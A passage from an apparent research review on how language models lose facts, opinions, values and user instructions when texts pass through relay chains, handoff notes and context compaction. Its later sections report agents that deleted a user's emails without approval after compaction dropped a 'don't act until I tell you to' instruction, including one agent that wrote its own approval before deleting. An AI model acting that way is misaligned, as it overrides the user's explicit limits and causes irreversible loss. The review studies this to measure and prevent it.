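| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Select the important parts | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 100 hops | 34% of details left |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Translate and preserve the meaning | Small models with 7 to 9 billion weights | 100 round trips | Slow loss through French, almost total loss in the mixed chains |
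| Zeng | Copy every fact | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 6 hops | At least 97.3% of facts left |
| Zeng | Copy every fact | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 hops | 61% to 82% of facts left |
| *The PIMMUR Principles* | Relay a message, with or without a request for accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 hops | Faster loss without the request |

Chain length can't explain the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek, because half of the quotes, percentages and hedges had disappeared from Gemini's messages within three hops. Weaker capability can't explain it either, because Gemini 3.0 Flash is far more capable than the 1.5B model that kept most of its twelve facts. The texts also differ. A newspaper article contains many details that a sensible editor would cut, while everything in a task brief might matter. The missing experiment is to give one model the same text under each instruction and run both chains for 100 hops.

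When models do the same task, their strength matters. After six hops, DeepSeek kept 18 to 37 points more than the small model, depending on the format. These two models differ in many ways besides size, so Zeng's results don't show how strong a model needs to be.

### Can one summary predict the end of a chain?

Most research on summaries covers a single round of summarizing. Besides abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 full medical articles that experts had summarized for the medical digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. Where the researchers could control the temperature, lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced those odds by 76%.

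It is tempting to assume that a chain of such summaries would end with nothing but broad conclusions. Whether it does depends on how often a model narrows a broad conclusion as well as how often it broadens a narrow one. If *a* is the chance that a narrow conclusion becomes broad at each hop, and *b* is the chance of the reverse, the long-run share of broad conclusions is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

When asked simply for a summary, DeepSeek increased the number of broad conclusions from 20 to 46 out of 100. This could happen if each hop made 32.5% of the narrower conclusions broad (*a* = 0.325) and none of the broad ones narrower (*b* = 0), in which case every chain would eventually end with a broad conclusion. But an *a* of 0.4 and a *b* of 0.3 would also produce 46 after one hop, and only 57% of chains would have a broad conclusion in the long run. We can't tell which is right from the total after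 one hop.

Peters and Chin-Yee's results allow a better estimate for two models. When they asked for accuracy, Llama 3.3 70B broadened 73 of the 80 narrow abstracts. The number with broad conclusions rose from 20 to 93, so Llama narrowed none of the 20 that were already broad. ChatGPT-4o narrowed at most one of them. If later hops worked like the first, all of Llama's chains and at least about 94% of ChatGPT-4o's would end with broad conclusions.

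That is a big assumption, because the second model in a chain reads a short summary instead of a scientific abstract. The estimate of *b* also rests on only 20 abstracts. Still, somebody could easily test the prediction by summarizing the summaries.

This is compatible with the sweetener chains, where strong claims became weaker, because a claim can become broader while its tone becomes less confident. "Sweeteners are used to help people manage their weight" sounds moderate, but it applies to people in general and mentions no study. The report on Dr. Osei's trial could similarly end up as "The drug may help patients recover faster," which keeps the "may" but omits that the trial had only 40 patients.

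Results after one hop also don't reliably predict which system will do best in a long chain, as Perez and colleagues found for toxicity. In the small model's relays, JSON ranked fourth of five formats after the first hop and second after the sixth. The sweetener chains might have looked almost unchanged after one hop, because if their range of certainty had shrunk at a constant rate, each hop would have removed only about 2% of it.

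## Do opinions and stated values shift as models pass them on?

When models pass on an opinion, they change how it sounds more than which side it favors. They drop arguments, tone down strong feelings and turn disagreements into lists of considerations. But when researchers had models relay arguments for and against two controversial policies, the models dropped about as much from each side.

The evidence addresses three questions: whether models preserve the values reported in a text when they pass it on, whether an agent keeps the values it is given (for example, through an instruction to play a certain character) as it works, and whether a group of agents can settle on a position that its members didn't start with. The models' weights stay fixed in all three cases, although values can also pass from model to model through training.

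### Three views of data privacy

In their third study, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a text about personal data through the same 100-hop relay as the library article. The text presented three perspectives: broad access to data helps institutions coordinate, large collections invite misuse, and limited collection can build trust but make services less responsive. It endorsed none of them and noted that every approach has costs.

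After 100 hops, an average of 0.91 out of three perspectives remained, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 hops. A perspective counted as present if the text contained at least two of its keywords. Only 59% of the final texts still acknowledged a trade-off.

Gemini also added lists. The original had none, but the final texts contained 1.13 numbered or bulleted lists on average. Words like "framework" and "pillars" became 74% more frequent, and instructions like "ensure" and "prioritize" almost tripled. If the texts shrank as much as the library article did, their length may explain some of the increase in these words, since a word that survives makes up a larger share of a shorter text.

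A judge model scored the texts from 1 (a presentation of views that people hold) to 5 (an analytical framework). The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29, but few texts can have ended near 3.29, because the standard deviation was 1.88, almost the largest possible on this scale. If the judge used whole numbers, more than four fifths of the texts must have scored 1 or 5. The chains therefore mostly ended at opposite ends of the scale, which doesn't fit a single shared default.

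The judge also scored how prescriptive the texts were. The average score rose only from 1.04 to 1.88, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that Gemini changed the presentation without favoring a position. The average is again misleading, because with a standard deviation of 1.46, roughly a fifth of the texts must have scored 4 or 5.

More importantly, the score doesn't measure which side a text favors. A prescriptive text could recommend that organizations balance access and privacy, which favors neither. A text that describes only the risks of data collection favors privacy even if it contains no instructions. To find out whether the relay favored one side, we would need to know which perspective usually remained, which we can't determine from the average of 0.91.

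### Both sides of a political dispute

The fourth study better tests whether a relay favors one side. One text was about allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes, and the other was about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each contained two arguments in favor and two against. Each side had one strong argument, which people find persuasive and readily think of, and one weak argument. The strong argument for apartments was affordable housing, and the weak one was lower carbon emissions.

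Ghafouri and Ferrara counted how many of each argument's eight key terms survived. After 100 hops, strong arguments retained 25% of their terms and weak ones 14%. The side an argument took made little difference, with 19% of terms surviving in arguments in favor and 20% in those against. On the campus speaker, the arguments against retained more terms, and the difference was statistically significant but less than one percentage point.

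When the researchers relayed each argument on its own, the strong ones had little or no advantage. The emissions argument kept 34% of its terms when relayed alone and 14% when it competed with other arguments. Under competition, the argument that a controversial speaker could damage the university's reputation fell from 38% to 15%, while the argument about physical safety stayed at 28% to 29%.

Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret this as a filter for quality, but the order of the arguments could also explain it. In both texts, the strong argument on each side came before the weak one, so a model that tends to keep each side's first argument would produce the same result. Putting the weak arguments first would distinguish the two explanations.

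People who read a relayed version of the campus text found it much less balanced than readers of the original did, rating it 4.46 out of seven on average instead of 6.46. Readers of the relayed version also considered safety more important and were less confident in their own position. Support for hosting the speaker was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.71 for the relayed version and 4.84 for the original.

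### From disgust to hope

Ghafouri and Ferrara then relayed five versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to a new city. They ranged from a flat announcement to one full of capitals, shaking and tears. A judge model scored their emotional intensity out of seven:

| Version | Before the relay | After 100 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
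| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Even the flattest version of these posts became flatter, and the endpoints were still 2.6 points apart, so the posts didn't approach a common level from both sides as the passages about sweeteners did. Deleting emotional words would be enough to produce this pattern.

A second set of posts expressed different emotions. After 100 hops, the judge still recognized the original emotion in 96% of the anxious posts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones. It recognized hope in only 32% of the hopeful posts and classed most of the others as joyful. It recognized disgust in 4% of the disgusted posts and classed 61% of them as hopeful.

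Gemini seems to have added some optimism to the angry posts. The judge rated each emotion separately on a scale from 0 to 5, and the hope in these posts rose from 0.02 to 1.51, which deletion doesn't easily explain. The judge also had to choose one of these five emotions, but that choice is weaker evidence because a fairly neutral message about a new job might have counted as hopeful for lack of a better option.

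When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked Gemini to share the final message with a human reader instead of another agent, the proportion of anxious posts that still counted as anxious fell from 96% to 27%. For angry posts, the equivalent figure fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. Naming a human audience changed these emotions far more than 100 hops between agents had, so the default depends on the stated audience even for the same model and text.

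### A preference for bad news

An early study of this kind found a bias in the opposite direction. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT stories that psychologists had already used in chains of people. At each hop, ChatGPT had to shorten the story and could leave out information. Each experiment had five chains of three hops.

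ChatGPT kept the same kinds of content that people tend to keep. It favored details that fit gender stereotypes by an estimated 6 percentage points, negative events over positive ones by 12, social information by 32 and warnings about dangerous products by 52. In one story, a man takes an old woman's bag and could be helping or robbing her. ChatGPT usually chose the negative interpretation of such ambiguities.

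Unlike the people who retold the story about gender stereotypes, ChatGPT already favored the stereotypical details at the first step of the chain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that human biases can arise in attention, memory or retelling, while a model's bias can come only from its training.

Most of the changes occurred at the first hop, and the story then stayed fairly stable. The study is therefore mainly evidence of selective omission in a single summary, although ChatGPT changed the meaning of the ambiguous details.

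*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* takes these results as a sign that the biases psychologists find in the laboratory also exist in the human culture that models learn from. Later findings don't all fit this interpretation. Perez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models, unlike people, had a strong bias toward factual information. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models usually exaggerate human biases and that many of these biases grow with each new generation of models.

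Gemini's optimistic tone and ChatGPT's tendency to keep bad news can both be true, since a summary can include every misfortune and still sound hopeful. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's judge rated the tone. The models are also about three years apart, and later training may have changed the bias. Relaying the older stories with a current model would help distinguish between these explanations.

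### A value that passes through three agents

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) tested whether a value included in one agent's instructions reaches agents that never received those instructions. Three copies of Qwen3-8B wrote an opinion piece together. A Planner made an outline, a Drafter turned it into about 250 words, and a Reviser polished the draft.

In half of the 36 runs, the instructions told the Planner to hold a particular value strongly. This was either detachment, meaning freedom from worldly concerns, or national security. The other two agents knew nothing about it. GPT-5 mini then scored how strongly each text endorsed the value, from 1 to 7:

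| Value | Did the Planner receive it? | Outline | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | No | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment | Yes | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security | No | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security | Yes | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

In one run about meaningful careers, the Planner recommended "detachment from materialistic concerns", and the phrase was still there in the Reviser's opening sentence.

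This is faithful copying. The runs without an added value couldn't show drift toward Qwen's default, because Qwen had written the outline and the text presumably reflected that default from the start. The runs with an added value could have shown a return to the default but didn't. However, they had only two handoffs, and their scores were so close to the maximum that a small weakening might not have been visible. The Drafter's job was also to follow the outline, so expressing a different opinion would have been a mistake.

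Liu and colleagues found much more resistance when agents had to state their own values. An agent answered yes-or-no questions about one of 56 values after seeing the answers of five others, some of which the researchers had pushed toward an extreme. They fitted a straight line to the results:

*y* = β · *x* + *c*

Here *x* is the average score of the five answers, *y* is the agent's own score, *c* is a constant, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the others. An agent with a β of 1 passes on any shift in full, and one with a β of 0 ignores the others. Averaged over all 56 values, β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, and was 0.41 for GPT-4o.

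The differences between values were even larger. With Qwen3-8B, β was low for values such as true friendship and self-discipline, and high for influence and preserving one's public image. If the line holds at every hop, a share β<sup>n</sup> of a shift remains after *n* hops. For three values that Liu and colleagues compared, the shares after five hops would be:

| β | Share of the shift left after 5 hops |
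|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90% |
| 0.59 | 7% |
| 0.28 | 0.2% |

They tested these values in a network with several layers of five agents each, influencing only the first layer. As expected, the shift lasted longest for the value with the highest β, and the value with the lowest β soon returned toward its usual level. The researchers had measured that level in runs without interference, so this is better evidence of drift toward a default than the opinion relays, although it covers only one model and three values.

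The pipeline preserved values better than β predicts. The β for national security is 0.81, so about 66% of the shift should have survived two handoffs, but all of it survived. The task probably explains the difference, since an agent developing an outline has less reason to return to its own view than one answering questions about its values.

Some of β also reflects the agent's response to the other agents' confidence. When the other agents wrote assertively but expressed no particular value, the agent's score still moved by 1.94 points out of ten, compared with 6.12 when they did express one.

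### Characters that fail from the start

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave agents whole value profiles and let them talk. They based about 1,200 characters on participants in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Each character had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing survival and security to valuing self-expression.

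The characters discussed topics such as water limits for farmers, unemployment benefits and the retirement age. Each took part in about six conversations on average, and a model summarized every conversation for the character's memory. Gemini 3 Flash then judged which values the characters expressed:

| Model | Matched the profile in the first two conversations | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
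| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These figures use the strict criterion, under which a character with traditional values has to express them clearly. Under a more lenient criterion, where a balanced position also counted, 37% to 53% of the characters matched their profiles and at most 2.4% drifted.

So most characters didn't express their assigned values even at the beginning. An instruction to be persuasive raised the odds of this failure about fivefold for GPT-4o and threefold for the other two models. Atif and colleagues suspect that the instruction makes models argue in whatever way works best rather than as the character would.

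Biographical details such as age, country and religion also seem to have interfered. In a smaller test with 82 characters, the researchers gave the models only the values. The share that matched rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma.

The models may still have default values despite the low drift rates, because a character that already expresses those values in the first conversation can't drift toward them. The measure is also fairly insensitive because it compares the first two conversations with the complete history, which includes those two.

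The characters' final values do suggest a shift in a common direction. At the start, 10.3% of the profiles combined traditional values with an emphasis on survival. At the end, the judge assigned this combination to 18.4% of GPT-4o's characters, 37.2% of Gemini's and 39.2% of Gemma's. Characters with balanced positions on both scales became rarer with all three models.

Yet this combination might not be the models' default. Atif and colleagues cite earlier research in which models leaned toward Western, liberal values, which are almost the opposite. Many of their topics were about jobs, prices and benefits, and a conversation about making a living may seem to emphasize survival whoever is speaking. Having the models discuss the same topics without assigned characters would provide the missing comparison. Some rare profiles, such as secular values with an emphasis on survival, also became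 more common, so the characters didn't all shift toward the same values.

### Groups that overrule their members

A group of agents may develop a preference even if none of them starts with one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "straight" and "gay". Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. New pairs then form, and each agent remembers its last five rounds.

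The researchers used four models, but all agents in a group were copies of the same model. An agent that remembers up to five rounds and chooses between two words can have 1,365 different memories, including an empty one. For each memory, the researchers recorded the model's probability of picking each word. They could then simulate thousands of agents without running the model every time, and they checked that the simulations closely matched games played by the models themselves.

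An agent's individual bias is its preference when its memory is empty. The group's bias is the share of repeated games that end with everyone using a particular word. In groups of 24, the relationship between the two took three forms:

- Llama 3.1 agents slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American", and their groups agreed on "Mexican" even more often.
- GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but their groups usually agreed on "African".
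- Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups agreed on "gay".

The explanation is that individual bias describes only the first move. What an agent does after a mismatch also matters. As an invented example, suppose every agent picks A or B with equal probability at first. After a match it repeats the word, but after a mismatch it picks A 60% of the time. If everyone plays once per round and a share *a* of a very large group picks A, the share in the next round is

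*a*² + 0.6 · 2*a*(1 − *a*) = 1.2*a* − 0.2*a*²

If 50% of the agents pick A at first, the share rises to 55%, 60%, then 65%, and eventually everyone picks A. The same happens if only 40% pick A at first, even though most members initially preferred B. But a pair of agents that starts at 50% agrees on A only about 60% of the time, because an early match on B settles the game. Such chance matches matter less in larger groups.

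Flint and colleagues' equation for very large groups applies the same idea to all 1,365 memories:

d*x*<sub>k</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub> · *x*<sub>j</sub> · *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*<sub>k</sub> is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after it meets one with memory *j*. The first term removes agents whose memories change, and the sums add those whose memory becomes *k*.

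Agreement on either word is a fixed point, since nothing changes once everyone uses it. In the invented example, agreement on A is stable after a small disturbance, but agreement on B is not. If a few agents switch from B to A, the share using A grows by about 20% per round. For some of the real word pairs, agreement on either word was stable, and the initial choices determined which one the agents settled on.

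The simulations confirmed that group size matters. With GPT-4o, the chance of agreeing on "African" rose from 60% in groups of three to 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and almost 100% in groups of 1,000. Some other combinations of models and words became this predictable with only two agents, while others needed around 10,000. Llama's preference switched from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more. For two of the word pairs, large Llama groups often failed to agree at all.

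These groups do not pass a text along a chain, but they show that an endpoint does not necessarily reflect a model's preference. Anyone who saw only the end of the Llama games would conclude that the model prefers "gay", the opposite of its first choice. The endpoint depends on the model's fixed tendencies, which include how it responds to every possible memory as well as its opening move.

Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning a mismatch between a group and its members, and they distinguish it from misalignment with human values. The words the agents choose from carry social meaning, but an agent that picks one to earn points isn't expressing an opinion. The prompt even asked the model to predict another player's choice, partly to avoid safety refusals.

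### Why the findings disagree

The studies seem to give conflicting answers about whether values survive, but they tested very different things:

| Study | Length | What could change | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | 100 hops | Perspectives, arguments and emotions in a text | Key terms and a judge model |
| Acerbi and Stubbersfield | 3 hops | Which parts of a story survive | Share of content retained |
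| Liu and colleagues, pipeline | 2 handoffs | A value in an opinion piece | Judge model |
| Atif and colleagues | About 6 conversations | A character's values | Judge model |
| Flint and colleagues | Up to 1,000 rounds | A choice between two words | Counts of choices |

Chain length explains little of the disagreement between studies. Gemini turned anxiety into hope in one step, ChatGPT made most of its changes at the first step, and most of Atif and colleagues' characters failed in their first two conversations. The task seems to matter more, since agents preserved a value when they had to develop someone else's outline but often returned to their own level of that value when they answered for themselves.

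The shift also depends on the model. The average β for Gemma 3 27B was almost twice that for Llama 3.3 70B. In Flint and colleagues' game, Qwen and Phi groups agreed on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups agreed on "his". So Ghafouri and Ferrara's finding that both political sides survive equally may not hold for models other than Gemini.

Relying on models as judges is another weakness. Atif and colleagues had two people evaluate 40 conversations and compared their ratings with those of two candidate judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people's agreement with Gemini 3 Flash was 0.41, and with GPT-5.2 only 0.10. A different judge could therefore have produced quite different drift rates. Liu and colleagues' main judge matched people much better, with a correlation of 0.83, but it was rating short answers about one value at a time.

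*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) warns that a judge can also share the biases it is supposed to detect. If the judge and the relaying model both treat a political position as neutral, the judge will miss a shift toward it. The counts of words and key terms avoid this problem, but they can't show whether an argument has turned into its opposite.

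A better test would use pairs of texts that argue for opposite sides with equal force. If models only soften opinions, both texts should become more moderate at about the same rate. If models favor one side, the text on that side should change less, and the other might eventually switch sides. Human judges from both political camps could score the texts without knowing how many times each had been passed on.

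## What is lost when an agent hands its work to a successor?

When an agent hands over unfinished work, what gets lost is mostly observations it couldn't yet explain and instructions about how to do the work, usually because the summary omits them. A successor that doesn't know about an instruction falls back on its model's default behavior, which can happen even if the summary contains nothing false.

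### Why a running summary is a chain

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, which is called its context window. An agent gradually fills this window with the user's instructions, its own messages and the results of every command it runs. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, describe what a typical system does when the text gets too long:

1. The software that runs the agent asks the model to summarize its progress, its main observations and the possible next steps.
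2. The summary replaces most of the history. In their version, the original instructions and the last few actions stay as they were.
3. The agent continues from this shorter text until it gets too long again.
4. The model then summarizes everything in the window, including the previous summary.

If *m*<sub>n</sub> is the *n*th summary and *w*<sub>n</sub> is the work done since the one before, then

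*m*<sub>n</sub> = summary of (*m*<sub>n−1</sub>, *w*<sub>n</sub>)

A running summary is a chain, even though a single agent seems to be doing all the work. An observation from the first hour of a job can be lost in any of the later summaries, while one from the last hour goes through only one.

A handover note between two agents has the same effect, because the second agent can't see the original history either.

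### Eight lives in an unfamiliar world

A note can fail because its writer never understood the task, or because the writer understood it but left something out. These causes are hard to tell apart on real tasks, since nobody knows exactly what the writer knew. Liu therefore built 56 small text games, called worlds, with rules that fit on a short list.

One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. The first button starts a timed operation and the second completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move first. If the agent takes more than three moves, everything stops. These rules don't appear on the screen, so the agent has to work out why lamps change and games end.

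Liu gave the objects random made-up names so that models couldn't rely on knowledge from training. Each round, or life, earned between zero and five marks. Because the layout and starting values changed from life to life, the next player could use a rule, which applied every time, but not a list of buttons to press.

The rules of each world fit into 300 characters. The model Liu used to check the worlds reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without a note and in 95.8% with a note by the world's designer. So if the agents' own notes failed, neither the length limit nor a lack of playing skill was enough to explain it.

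In the main comparison, one agent played eight lives and remembered all of them, while a relay of eight agents played one life each and passed on only a 300-character note. These are the average marks for lives five to eight, next to those of agents that had no information at all:

| Model | No information | Relay | One agent with full history | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
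| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gained 2.45 marks from its own history but only 1.81 from notes, so about a quarter of the gain was lost.

The relays kept improving to the end, but slowly. By the eighth life, they had reached the level a single agent reached after 2.5 to 4.1 lives. Tessler's chains of people, by contrast, nearly kept up with individual players.

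Relays lost more in worlds that their model took longer to understand. Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in worlds that it could solve alone within two lives, and 1.01 marks in those it solved after the fourth life or never. A player can write down a rule that one life reveals, but when a rule only becomes clear from comparing several lives, the first players don't know which of their observations matter, and they leave them out.

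### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

The relay differs from the single agent in three ways: the player changes, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each note builds on the previous one. Liu separated these effects by running two more kinds of relay. In the first, each new agent read the full record of all earlier lives, so nothing was compressed. In the second, each new agent again received only 300 characters, but the writer of each note could consult the full record.

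Let *M* be the score of the single agent, *F* the score of new agents that read the full record, *C* the score with notes written from the record, and *R* the score of the ordinary relay. Then

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

The first difference on the right is the cost of changing the agent, the second is the cost of compressing once, and the third is the cost of compressing repeatedly. Liu measured all three on the ten worlds where each model's relay had lost the most:

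| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Share of the loss due to repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Changing the agent did not clearly hurt performance, and new Astra agents did slightly better than the one that had played all the earlier lives. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing notes based on earlier notes. Terra lost about as much from summarizing the record once as from this repetition, so a weaker model apparently also has trouble summarizing a record it can read in full.

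The 70% and 82% figures may be a little too high. Liu chose these worlds because the relays had done badly there, and some of those poor results might have been due to chance. On all 56 worlds, access to the record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol had lost, or about 61%.

Longer notes helped too. On its ten worst worlds, Sol's score rose from 1.65 with 300-character notes to 3.83 with 1,500-character notes, close to the 3.47 it scored with short notes written from the record. A longer note has room for observations that the writer can't explain yet. Changing the instructions made little difference. Sol scored 1.98 when Liu asked the writers to revise the previous note, and 1.57 when they had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open.

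Judging from its notes, Sol rarely corrupted the rules it passed down the chain. When one note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. But a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. From the fifth life on, the notes stated about half of the rules correctly and only 6% incorrectly.

Liu connects the loss to the theory of iterated learning, in which chains move away from the evidence and toward what learners already expect. These results fit the move away from the evidence well, but there is little sign of a move toward prior expectations. On Sol's ten worst worlds, 65% of the text in the later notes described what had happened in a single game, 18% made false claims and 16% stated true rules. The false claims might reflect what Sol expects of games in general, but testing this would require comparing them with Sol's guesses about a world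 it has never played.

### "Don't act until I tell you to"

Liu's agents lost knowledge that they had to discover for themselves. Agents can also lose instructions that a user gave them in plain words.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, wrote on X that she had told her agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It reportedly started deleting after the inbox's size triggered a compaction.

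This incident prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to recreate the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox with 460 emails. The user asked it to go through them and suggest what to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to." Only this instruction prevented the agent from using its delete tool.

When the history exceeded 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it. A scripted user then wrote something like "Continue", which didn't authorize any deletions. Wang and colleagues produced 20 compacted histories and continued each one with five different phrases, making 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 30 of them. It had never done so before compaction, although that result rests on only 20 separate histories.

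The summaries kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%).

In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had only asked for suggestions. This was more than an omission, because the summary included an instruction the user never gave. The agent went on to delete ten emails.

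Repeating the instruction right after the compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Preserving an instruction is therefore necessary but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

### How many instructions survive?

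Wang and colleagues then tested 15 such instructions, which they call side constraints. For example, the agent must use metric units, must never write the user's phone number into a file, or must search the web before every answer. They placed each instruction at the start of a long history of chats, tool use or online research, and compacted the result using eight combinations of methods and prompts.

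On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but the results ranged from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods don't write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, the other deletes individual words, and both lost nearly every constraint. Without them, the average would be about 23%.

GPT-5.4 mini, the model with the highest result, preserved 98% of constraints in the research histories but only 7% in the chats when its template had a heading for them. The shorter chat histories, which the other models summarized, combined about 128 separate conversations on average. A reader could easily think that an instruction at the top of one belonged to an earlier topic, even though it was explicitly written to apply for the rest of the session. But constraints also disappeared from more realistic material. No method preserved more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that software developers had written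 into real requests.

The length of the history mattered a great deal. In the tool-use histories, summaries preserved up to about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the history grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, which left the same space for far more material.

Wang and colleagues' solution was to store constraints separately from the summary. A small model read every user message, copied any lasting instruction to a list, and attached the list to each new summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints. In the chats, asking for a summary that included every constraint preserved at most 38% of them, compared with 90% for the list.

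### Back to the default

If an instruction disappears, the agent does whatever it would have done without it. Sometimes that happens to be what the user wanted, since a model might well give the height of Mount Everest in meters anyway. The share of answers that comply can therefore make compaction look better than it is. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

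*ER* = (*c*<sub>after</sub> − *c*<sub>without</sub>) / (*c*<sub>direct</sub> − *c*<sub>without</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>after</sub> is the model's compliance rate after compaction, *c*<sub>without</sub> is its default rate when nobody has given the instruction, and *c*<sub>direct</sub> is its rate when the instruction comes right after the summary. An *ER* of 0 means the agent behaves as if it had never received the instruction, and an *ER* of 1 means compaction did not reduce compliance.

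As an invented example, suppose a user tells an agent to state the number of patients whenever it mentions a medical trial. Without this instruction, the agent does so 40% of the time. It does so 90% of the time if the instruction follows the summary, and 50% of the time after an ordinary compaction. Then

*ER* = (50 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 20%

Half of the answers still give the number of patients, but only a fifth of the instruction's effect is left.

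Solving the formula for *c*<sub>after</sub> shows the connection to priors:

*c*<sub>after</sub> = *ER* · *c*<sub>direct</sub> + (1 − *ER*) · *c*<sub>without</sub>

This is a weighted average of the instructed behavior and the default, as the Gaussian learner's estimate was a weighted average of its input and its prior mean. As *ER* falls, behavior approaches the default.

However, this can happen without any of the summaries drifting. Suppose one summary in five preserves the instruction perfectly and the other four omit it, and the model that reads the summary falls back on its default when the instruction is missing. Compliance is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, as in the example.

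Wang and colleagues' data fit this explanation fairly well. In the tool-use histories, the compliance rate was 46.1% by default and 98.4% with a direct instruction. With one prompt, gpt-oss-120b preserved 36.3% of the constraints. If omission were the only cause, compliance after compaction should have been 46.1 + 0.363 × (98.4 − 46.1), or about 65%. It was 60.7%. With another prompt, which preserved only 18.5%, the same calculation predicts 56%, and the actual rate was 58.5%. Omission therefore leaves little for drift in the summaries to explain.

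Even without compaction, an instruction apparently loses much of its influence when it is far back in a long text. When the agent could still read the full history, with the constraint at the very beginning, it complied only 65% of the time.

The inbox experiment shows a change in only one direction, from caution to action. Two constraints on Wang and colleagues' list could be used to test for drift toward the default from both sides. One tells the agent to make changes without asking, and the other tells it to wait for approval. If compaction removes both, an agent given the first should become more cautious and an agent given the second less so, until they behave alike.

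Jiang and colleagues measure the effect on behavior in another way. They calculate how much the model's probabilities for its next words differ between the compacted and the original history:

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(π(· | compacted) ‖ π(· | original))

π stands for the model's probabilities, and the result is zero if the two histories lead to identical behavior. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to keep this difference low while completing its tasks. It did 4.6 percentage points better on research questions and 4.3 points better on programming tasks than a model they had trained only to succeed. The measure would detect a lost instruction as soon as it affected what the agent did. But it has no direction, so researchers would still need a run without the instruction to see whether the agent had moved toward its default.

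### High scores, missing rules

An agent can lose its instructions and still get an excellent score. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two other commercial models as they worked for hours on difficult tasks. These included reproducing the results of research papers and rebuilding a program without access to its code.

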